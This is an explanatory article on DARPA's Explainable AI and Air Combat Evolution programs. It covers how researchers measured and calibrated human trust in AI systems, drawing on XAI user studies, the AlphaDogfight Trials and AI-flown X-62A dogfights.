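# DARPA's Explainable AI and Air Combat Evolution programs and pilots' trust in AI

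## Why DARPA made trust a research goal

From 2016 on, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded two programs that studied how people come to trust the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they operate, and whether they trust them to the right degree. In Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), researchers built systems that give users reasons for their outputs. In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), researchers put AI software in control of fighter aircraft, first simulated and later real, and studied the pilots who had to work with it.

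The problem behind both programs predates modern AI. A capable machine is of little use if its operators ignore it, and dangerous if they rely on it at the wrong moment. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

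Machine learning made the problem harder. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps, using symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of those steps, but they were expensive and brittle. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the solicitation that opened the first program, argued that newer systems, which learn their own internal representations from data, work better but are less able to explain their results. An operator deciding whether to believe such a system has little evidence except its past results.

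### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Researchers distinguish between trust and trustworthiness, which people conflate in everyday speech. Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to harm. SoarTech, an ACE contractor, later adopted this definition. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs in a given situation. A pilot can therefore have a great deal of trust in software that is largely untrustworthy.

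Trust is calibrated, or appropriate, when it matches the system's trustworthiness, so that people rely on the system when they should and not otherwise. Over-trust leads to what researchers call misuse, in which people rely on a system when they would do better without it. Under-trust leads to disuse, in which people don't use a system that would outperform them.

Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from the act of relying on something. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A pilot's behavior alone therefore may not show how much the pilot trusts the system.

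To turn these definitions into something a computer could check during a flight, SoarTech borrowed a test from two Japanese researchers. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a talk about the company's work on dogfighting, set it out with three probabilities:

- *R*, the reliability of the AI: the chance that it will succeed at the task.
- *E*, the user's estimate of *R*, which stands for the user's trust.
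- *S*, the user's own skill: the chance that the user will succeed by hand.

Over-trust means that *E* > *S* while *S* > *R*, so the user thinks the AI is the better performer when it is actually the worse one. Under-trust is the reverse, *E* < *S* while *S* < *R*. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the test works.

| Own skill (*S*) | AI's reliability (*R*) | User's estimate (*E*) | Result |
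|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Over-trust: the user relies on the AI and would do better alone |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Under-trust: the user works by hand and would do better with the AI |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.99 | No alarm: the estimate is too high, but relying is still the right choice |

The user in the third row puts the AI's reliability at 0.99 when it is actually 0.85. By the plainer definition, which counts any estimate above the true reliability as over-trust, this user over-trusts. The case passes the three-quantity test because that test is based on the choice between relying and not relying, and the user chooses correctly. The mistaken estimate does no harm as long as the AI stays better than the user. But if the fight moves into conditions the software handles badly and *R* drops to 0.60, a user whose estimate stays at 0.99 will keep relying on the AI when they shouldn't.

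Okamura and Yamada (2020), whose paper *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* is the source of the test, began with the simpler definition but brought in the user's skill because *E* is hard to measure. An observer can see whether a person hands the task to the machine or keeps it, and that choice shows which of the two the person thinks is better. In their experiment, volunteers looked for potholes in road images from a simulated drone. The drone's automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad, and the researchers designed the images so that people working by hand would average above 75 percent. The correct choice was therefore to use the automatic inspection in good weather and to inspect by hand in bad weather.

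SoarTech's version drops one detail of the original, the distinction between users' actual skill and the skill they believe they have. Okamura and Yamada used self-estimated skill in the first comparison, because that is what people compare with a machine when deciding whether to rely on it, and actual skill in the second. Taylor's slide uses a single figure for both. The two versions agree only if users judge their own skill accurately, which is a lot to assume of fighter pilots or anyone else. In another invented case, a pilot with a true skill of 0.70 believes it is 0.90 and correctly rates the AI at 0.85. The pilot will fly by hand and do worse as a result. The original test classifies this as under-trust, but SoarTech's formula detects no error, since the pilot has misjudged only their own skill and not the AI's.

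### Two programs and two aims

DARPA published the XAI solicitation on August 10, 2016. Research began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. The stated goal was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and the word "appropriately" was deliberate. At a meeting for prospective bidders the day after the announcement, program manager Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions that users of existing systems could not answer, including "When can I trust you?" With an explainable system, the user should be able to say "I know when to trust you," which implies also knowing when not to. A year later, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented a diagram in which an explanation may at first produce either trust or mistrust. Appropriate trust comes later, as the user improves their mental model (their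 picture of how the system works and when it will succeed or fail). According to *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), a paper of advice for researchers in the field, DARPA's announcement brought the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among them.

Press coverage was less careful. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) described the agency as believing that people will not make full use of AI until they trust it won't fail. Trusting a system not to fail would be over-trust if it sometimes does.

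DARPA intended XAI mostly for users outside the cockpit. The solicitation's examples were an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on later missions. These users have time to read an explanation, but a pilot in a dogfight has hardly any. ACE's approach was instead to let pilots see the AI perform in increasingly realistic settings and measure how their trust changed.

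DARPA announced ACE on May 8, 2019, under Dan Javorsek, an Air Force officer with a PhD in physics. DARPA's *ACE* lists four challenges: improve the AI's performance in individual and small-team maneuvers, build and calibrate trust in those maneuvers, extend both performance and trust to larger battles with many kinds of aircraft, and build the infrastructure for experiments with full-scale jets. DARPA (2020) planned for the companies and the university institute that wrote the dogfighting algorithms to test them in simulation, then on small unmanned aircraft, and then on full-scale aircraft in 2023. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works won $10.6 million to scale the algorithms up from single fights to large exercises.

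SoarTech, of Ann Arbor, Michigan, received a contract for the trust research, worth $4.8 million according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers choose SoarTech to develop artificial intelligence (AI)*. SoarTech named the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory among its partners. ACE was still running in April 2024, when Breaking Defense (2024) described it as a program "seeking to increase human trust" in autonomous platforms.

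From the start, DARPA intended ACE to "increase trust in combat autonomy", according to the program page. DARPA also promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. It listed calibrating and increasing together, as though they were parts of the same task, but calibrating trust means increasing it only when trust starts out too low.

In the first row of the table, the pilot's skill is 0.70, the AI's reliability is 0.55, and the pilot's estimate of that reliability is 0.80. Calibration requires the estimate to fall below 0.70. Impressive demonstrations that raised it to 0.90 would serve the goal of increasing trust, but they would also make the pilot rely more firmly on software that fights worse than the pilot does. Taylor acknowledged in the SoarTech talk that calibration sometimes requires telling the user to trust the system less, which he called counterintuitive.

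A second remedy is to improve the AI. If its developers raise its reliability from 0.55 to 0.85, the software becomes trustworthy enough that relying on it is the right decision, even though the pilot's estimate is still 0.80. A program that took this approach could therefore report large gains in the AI's skill, and even a better match between pilots and machines, without learning anything about how pilots form their trust.

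In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA's announcement of ACE, Javorsek promised that the scenarios would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident that the algorithms were trustworthy in "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". This order is sensible, and DARPA never proposed to persuade pilots to trust an unproven system. But the pilots' confidence may be misplaced, so the safeguard is only as good as the match between their confidence and the algorithms' actual reliability.

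Pilots also could not wait for a long safety record before deciding whether to trust the AI. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (September 2022), Javorsek compared air combat with self-driving cars, whose makers had worked toward full autonomy for some twenty years, driving thousands of vehicles hundreds of millions of miles. For air combat, the Air Force had one test aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He quoted an estimate that it takes 275 million miles to prove a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver. No fighter program will ever have an equivalent record. Pilots would have to base their trust on little evidence, which is a reason both to measure that trust and to be wary of trying to increase it.

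### Why a dogfight

A dogfight is air combat at ranges where the pilots can see each other. DARPA acknowledged when it announced ACE that dogfights should be rare in the future, but it chose them partly because the problem is well defined. The aircraft behave in highly nonlinear ways, but the objective is clear, the outcome is measurable, and physics limits what an aircraft can do. At an event that FedScoop covered in *The AI warfighter is coming, and it starts with dogfighting*, Javorsek complained that the media had treated the dogfight as the height of human creativity, when in reality it is "a pretty simple problem to solve".

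The other reason concerned pilots. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight soon after they learn to take off, navigate and land, and DARPA describes dogfighting as a crucible in which they refine both their performance and trust. ACE would train the software the same way, beginning with basic one-on-one maneuvers, while instructor pilots watched. In his *Air Combat Simulation and Training* slides, Javorsek (2021) gives the principle as using existing methods designed for humans to mature the autonomy and build trust in it. He liked to compare working with AI to riding a horse, and told Nextgov's podcast *Critical Update* (2021) that people new to horses tend to think of the animal as "a biological motorcycle", when riding is a partnership with another mind.

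DARPA also meant the dogfight as an intermediate step. The notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019) places it between the physics-based automation that operators already generally trust and the more complex teamwork that mixed groups of manned and unmanned aircraft will need. The plan relies on trust earned in dogfights carrying over to that teamwork. Lee and See give some reason to doubt this. They call trust functionally specific when a person trusts one function of a machine rather than the whole machine, and they consider such specificity part of appropriate trust. A pilot with well-calibrated trust who has seen an AI win close-range gunfights should therefore keep an open mind about how it will handle a long-range missile engagement.

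At the end of these steps, the human would decide the overall strategy of an engagement, select and rank the targets, and pick the weapon. The AI would handle the details of maneuver and tactics, both in the pilot's own aircraft and in the unmanned ones flying with it. The pilot would go from operating one airplane to being what DARPA calls a mission commander. This was part of a larger idea, "mosaic warfare", in which commanders combine a few expensive manned aircraft with many cheap unmanned ones that they can rearrange or replace as losses occur. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* observed at the time that measuring how far trained fighter pilots trust experimental software "when death is on the line" is much harder than measuring how far people trust a phone's driving directions.

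The arrangement also takes away the usual way to correct misplaced trust, which is to watch the machine work. Lee and See write that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. A mission commander focused on the wider battle can check on the AI only occasionally, even though it is flying the commander's own aircraft.

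## Building trust through explanations: the Explainable AI program

An operator who cannot watch a machine closely can still use it well if they know in advance where it fails. XAI tried to teach users this. Users who understood the system well enough could hand over the work it does well, keep the rest, and leave most of its individual decisions unsupervised.

### The intended chain

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe the sequence of effects DARPA expected. The system gives the user a decision or recommendation with an explanation, which corrects the user's mental model. The user then does the task better, accepting the system's good outputs and overriding its bad ones. Trust that started too high or too low comes to match what the system can do.

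Okamura and Yamada's pothole-spotting drone, which did better than people in good weather and worse in bad, shows why the mental model matters. Suppose the two kinds of weather are equally common and a user knows only the drone's average accuracy, 70 percent. That estimate is correct but lower than people's own accuracy, so the user inspects every image by hand and loses the drone's advantage on clear days. A user who learns from explanations that the software needs a sharp image can work out when to use it.

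Any step in the chain can fail. A user may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand the system well but have no time to act on that understanding.

DARPA funded three strategies for producing explanations:

- Deep explanation alters a neural network, or adds to one, so that it produces explanations as well as answers. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual units inside an image-recognition network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.
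- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow from the start. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of branching questions, which a user can retrace. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used a family of models that includes decision trees to recognize activities in cooking videos.
- Model induction leaves the original system as it is and runs experiments on it. Researchers vary the inputs, record how the outputs change, and fit a simpler model to the results. Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, applied this to software that detects pedestrians. A model of this kind might reveal that the software would have detected a pedestrian it missed if that person had worn brighter clothes.

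An induced model is only an approximation, and users may learn something false from it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes widely used tools, including LIME, for blurring the distinction between correlation and causation, and warns that explanations can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the predicted outcome. A user who believes such an explanation ends up with a worse mental model than before.

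DARPA also expected explainable systems to be somewhat less accurate, since the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. This trade-off did not always hold. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing by Turek, the program's manager, describes how a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation algorithm to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture. Accuracy rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds. These figures do not measure users' trust in the software.

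### How DARPA tested the idea

The program's two test areas, data analytics and autonomy, matched the two kinds of user in the solicitation. The analyst would have to weed out false alarms from an algorithm that searches video, images and text. The operator would review an autonomous system's behavior after each simulated mission. Of the eleven teams that developed explainable systems, five worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. Some of the autonomy teams had aviators in mind. Oregon State University planned its interface for test pilots deciding whether to accept a system, and the Palo Alto Research Center planned to evaluate its explanations of a simulated drone with drone operators and analysts.

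The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led a twelfth team. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, describes the team's task as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers. The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, drew up a template with IHMC's help for experiments with four conditions. Users would work with the explainable system giving full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first three conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, and the comparison with the conventional system shows any loss of performance from making the AI explainable.

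The framework had five measures of whether an explanation worked, apart from the accuracy of the AI itself:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Does the explanation meet criteria set in advance? |
| Satisfaction | Do users rate it as complete, useful and accurate? |
| Mental model | Can users predict what the system will do in a new situation? |
| Task performance | Do users do the job better? |
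| Appropriate trust and reliance | Do users know when to trust the system and when not to? |

Calibrated trust appears only in the last row, which is also one of the harder things to measure. Satisfaction takes a short questionnaire.

By the time of Turek's briefing, about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's user studies. Such testing is rare in explainable AI research. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, a team there went through 18,254 papers in the field and found that only 126, or 0.7 percent, had validated their methods with people. The team had expected 30 or 40 percent.

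Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, which makes sense, since a user who blindly accepts a correct answer loses nothing. But interpreting explanations took mental effort, which could make performance worse. The slide with these findings gives no effect sizes, and the only report it cites is from May 2019 and covers the first phase of evaluations.

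The preference for explanations is weak evidence about trust, because people can like explanations that mislead them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University on matching scientific papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident, but their decisions got worse.

Some XAI results concerned calibration or understanding more directly. Gunning and Aha report that a Rutgers University team helped users calibrate their trust in an image classifier's predictions by explaining them with well-chosen examples. In later work by Rutgers and GE Healthcare on collapsed lungs, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. This is good evidence that professionals had an accurate mental model of the algorithm.

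Most participants had little in common with radiologists or warfighters. About 10,800 of the 12,700 took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Lee and See define trust as involving exposure to harm, and it is hard to see what harm an online worker risks by believing an image classifier.

The Berkeley team let users give a self-driving system advice as written rules, which raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The advice also made the simulated driving safer, so trust and trustworthiness both rose, but that doesn't establish whether the two became closer to each other.

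### Oregon State: explanations as lessons

The Oregon State team started by asking when users would want a particular AI to make decisions for them, a question that comes close to defining calibrated trust. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the series of experiments it took to help users answer it.

In the first study, 124 people watched an AI agent (software that chooses its own actions) play a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four quadrants. One group got no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the agent's choice depended on. A third saw bar charts of the rewards the agent predicted for each option, and a fourth got both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing it and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session,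 they wrote how they thought the agent worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with none. Predictions were erratic in all four groups and showed no sign of improving over the session.

The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an agent that had no coherent model of its own, so they built one that plans ahead in a version of the video game StarCraft II. For each decision, it constructs a tree of possible moves and the game states it predicts will follow, which a person can inspect branch by branch. This can expose flaws in the agent's reasoning. For example, according to AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), an agent may plan on damaged bases being repaired, which the game does not allow. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021)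 argues that people can check even a superhuman agent this way, because they only have to judge single steps. In a comparison with 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 comments on the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who saw explanations without the look-ahead made 20.

Participants still had to invent their own method of studying the agent, which took much of their effort. The team gave them one by adapting the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. A facilitator introduces the domain and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator then reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the agent identifies what did happen, describes why, and writes down what they learned. The seventh and final step is to draw lessons from all the decisions together. Participants had to commit to a prediction before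 they saw each move, so that they would not just go along with whatever the agent did.

The final experiment tested this procedure on people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI. Participants looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning, and the researchers scored them against a list of ten that had arisen naturally in training. Those who followed the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for those who did not (p < .0001, meaning chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 tries). They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, their full account of the experiment, that having participants label the flaws may have helped them recognize the general problem behind individual instances.

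Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference came from the procedure. People left on their own missed many of the agent's flaws, even with a full view of its reasoning. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI is a form of education, and that researchers should stop treating explanations as objects to deliver. But their last experiment measured how well people find flaws, and a person can know an agent's flaws and still misjudge when to use it.

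### Charles River: nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics had a more basic problem with an agent it trained to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player fills in a board while dodging enemies (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). The team used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. The agent played about as well as a person. It would head toward an enemy and turn away at the last moment, which looked clever. But the team's explanation software could not produce a sensible reason for anything the agent did.

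The fault was in the agent, whose score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player somewhere else, although some of these changes should have made the game easier. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says to, but wouldn't know what to do in a different scene. Other learning algorithms had similar trouble, though training in many variants of a game helped. Someone who had only watched the agent play ordinary Amidar would have had good reason to trust it and no warning that small changes could make it fail.

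The company tried telling users about this brittleness. Its interface plotted two quantities during play. The first was the gap between the agent's expected score and the score it went on to get. The second was the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in its training, as represented in the agent's own network. Colored borders showed whether the agent would keep at least 75 percent of its usual score if the board changed in particular ways. The score gap could not be used in real time because calculating it required playing each game to its end.

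Eighteen people tested the interface, some with the explanations and some without. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports a statistically significant increase in trust in its abstract, but the results are less clear. Trust averaged 3.32 on a five-point scale with explanations and 2.6 without, a difference just short of the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .058). "User acceptance" did rise significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02 (p = .03), but it was measured with questions about whether the interface helped people understand the agent, and the comparison group's interface had no explanations. Explanations made hardly any difference to how well participants predicted the agents' performance. If people trusted a brittle agent more without getting better at foreseeing its failures, the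 explanations may have done more harm than good.

The company's final study had a better design. In a small StarCraft II scenario, the player commanded two groups of five marines and could hand one group over to an AI agent. The researchers sabotaged the agent so that it failed under specific conditions, in about a third of the attacks. For example, it stopped shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the number of marines was odd. Participants therefore had a real choice about when to rely on the agent, and there was a correct answer.

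The researchers called the players' first ideas about the agent "impressively wrong". After a few failures, some players declared the AI terrible and did not want to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many thought of the agent as a person who was overwhelmed or scared of big enemies, and one saw elaborate tactics in what may have been a simple rule to attack the nearest enemy. This is the opposite of the mistake Javorsek complained about in new riders, who take an animal with a mind for a motorcycle.

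Explanations improved participants' mental models and scores, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. Participants used the agent more when it was going to do well and less when it was going to fail. Some also moved their own marines to lure enemies out of the quadrant where the agent failed. Of the XAI studies described here, this one comes closest to showing the whole intended chain, from explanation to appropriate reliance. Participants needed a good deal of teaching, though, with a guided tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and reflected on them. The researchers had also planted the agent's flaws as rules, so participants had something definite to discover, unlike with the Amidar agent.

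### Evidence since the program ended

Outside the program, explanations have added little to people's performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose among set answers. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09. The latter advantage was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The kind of explanation made no significant difference.

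This is discouraging for analysts who read an explanation next to each recommendation. It applies less to operators who study a system between missions, because Haag excluded experiments that gave explanations only after a task, to prepare for the next one. The meta-analysis leaves the Oregon State and Charles River results, which came from reviewing recorded games, largely unaffected. Haag also measured accuracy, not trust calibration.

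The most relevant later study for pilots comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. At a desktop computer, the aviators did four tasks at once, all modeled on cockpit work: tracking a target, watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Automation could take over any of the tasks and did each about as well as a novice, with a target score of 85 percent on tracking and 80 percent on the other three.

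Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions, which combined two displays with two ways of handing over control. The transparent display had a panel showing the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in, and the opaque display lacked this panel. In voluntary handoffs, the system suggested automating a task and the aviator decided. In forced handoffs, the system took or returned the task without the aviator's approval.

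Transparency did not significantly raise trust (p = .098), and it increased the aviators' workload (p = .002). The aviators trusted the system more when they could decide on transfers of control for themselves (p = .002). They did not report understanding the system better with the transparent panel. Their average ratings of understanding ranged from 4.96 to 5.16 out of seven across the four sessions, and the two lowest were from the sessions with the panel. Berkeley's result with advice to self-driving cars was similar, in that people's trust depended more on having a say than on being told the reasons.

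With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of transparency. Its panel also displayed when a simple rule would switch the automation on, and such a rule is far easier to explain than a neural network's choice of maneuver. The trust score combined a questionnaire with measures of reliance and of how long aviators kept looking at tasks the automation was handling. Reliance is hard to interpret in sessions where aviators had no choice about it. Vogl and colleagues interpret the higher trust scores with voluntary handoffs as a sign of better calibrated trust. But the automation was equally reliable in every session, and higher trust is better calibrated only if the aviators had trusted it too little before.

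## Building trust through demonstrated skill: from simulated dogfights to Kendall's flight

ACE relied on demonstrations more than on explanations. A demonstration can calibrate pilots' trust only if it resembles the conditions in which they will later depend on the AI. A pilot who sees the AI in an easy test and expects the same performance in a hard one will trust it too much.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

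The first demonstration was a contest between AI agents in simulated F-16s, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran for DARPA from late 2019 to August 2020. The eight teams were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech, which was also ACE's contractor for trust research. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) lists three questions the organizers wanted to answer: whether an AI could learn to dogfight, whether DARPA could attract companies from outside the defense industry, and whether a contest would speed up development. None of these questions concerns trust, but Javorsek said the goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

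The rules, which Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out in full, made the fight simpler than a real one. The aircraft did not fire guns. An imaginary cone, two degrees wide, extended from each aircraft's nose, and an opponent inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away lost health every second at the rate

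(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

where *d* is the distance in feet. The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it sank below 1,000 feet. If both survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The agents always had their opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. A real pilot must estimate much of this by sight and from imperfect instruments, and has no gauge of the enemy's health. APL built the human contestant a virtual-reality display that showed roughly the information the agents received, but the pilot had to read it while flying.

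Heron, a small company, won with an agent called Falco. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained Falco by reinforcement learning over about five weeks and billions of simulated dogfights. Falco trained against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, controls and network designs, so it could not succeed by learning the habits of a single opponent. It adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so 50 times, and Heron credited the slower rate for Falco's smoother aim. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and the company focused on eliminating this before the final.

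On August 20, 2020, after beating Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4, Falco fought a human. The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and was a graduate of the Air Force's elite weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes, mostly with head-on shots as the two aircraft first met. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In the last fight, Banger survived longer by descending to the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had been weak. Falco could not learn between fights, so a longer match might have been closer.

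Sitting in a chair gave Banger an advantage over real combat, since he felt none of the g-forces that wear a pilot down. But the head-on shots that decided the match broke the Air Force's training rules, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict the angles from which they may shoot. Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger said years of training under the rules build habits that the AI could exploit.

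The pilots drew fairly narrow conclusions. Banger told Aviation Week that denying trust in the AI's fine motor control and ability to score kills would show "a lack of integrity". This is trust in a particular function, and the five fights were good evidence for it. C4ISRNET reported that Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the match for DARPA, told viewers that pilots "trust what works", and that this AI worked in one specific scenario. Officials on the broadcast said that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would give it control in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust anything "that's in simulation and modeling alone".

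Javorsek would count the event a success if it convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was intelligent and creative. DeMay and colleagues present the result as one way to build confidence in AI, but they don't report measuring anyone's trust before or after the match. The contest showed that an agent could outfight an expert under these rules, but the evidence of its effect on other fighter pilots is anecdotal.

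### Novelty and explainability

For Javorsek, the contest also had a lesson about how to build agents. His 2022 slides compare four approaches:

| Approach | Explainability | Potential for novel tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, as in traditional autopilots | Very high | None |
| Expert system, with a larger set of hand-written rules | Good | Limited |
| Hybrid of rules and learning | Some | Some |
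| End-to-end reinforcement learning | Very little | High |

An agent trained end to end learns how to move the stick in each situation entirely by trial and error. It may find tactics that no instructor would teach, but no one wrote down the reasons for them. Javorsek considered hybrids the best of both worlds because rules make part of the agent's behavior explainable, while learning leaves room for new tactics.

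The choice also affects testing. Engineers can easily check that a rule-based system follows its rules, but they can never be sure that the rules cover every situation. Training a learned agent runs the software through a vast number of situations, but engineers have no complete set of rules to check it against. Javorsek warned testers to expect a mismatch between simulation and reality with either kind.

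Some of these structures explain little about an agent's decisions, as Lockheed Martin's runner-up shows. The team had trained three neural networks for different parts of a fight, and a fourth network chose which of them should fly. An observer could see which network was in control and roughly infer what the agent was trying to do, but not why that network had been chosen or why it moved the stick as it did, because learned networks made both decisions. This agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, so some structure was compatible with expert-level fighting.

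Shield AI, whose software later flew the Air Force secretary, combines traditional hand-designed methods with reinforcement learning, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). Such a hybrid's explanations are mainly useful to engineers and test pilots before a flight.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA skipped the planned flights on small unmanned aircraft, saving a year or more, because the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California had a suitable aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. The VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and new computers and software added in 2022 let AI agents fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022, when agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL fought simulated opponents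 with simulated weapons. The team found no major problems, but some results differed from those in the simulator.

Developers had to change the agents before flying them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so developers added structural limits and taught the agents the training rules that Falco had ignored. The Air Force reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The team could sometimes load a new version while the jet was in the air.

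In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. Over two weeks, the AI agents progressed from defensive flying to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph. In some fights the X-62A started at a disadvantage. Two pilots on board monitored it and switched between agents but never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told The Debrief that the agents never broke the training rules.

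The pilots' decision to leave the AI in control may not show that they trusted it, because they had other protection. The Air Current describes the X-62A's "safety trips", a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. If the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot on ACE, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. He was confident in the safety trips, and a pilot with that confidence can calmly let an AI fly while having little trust in the AI itself. The announcement that pilots never used their own switch also doesn't cover whether or how often the automatic system stepped in.

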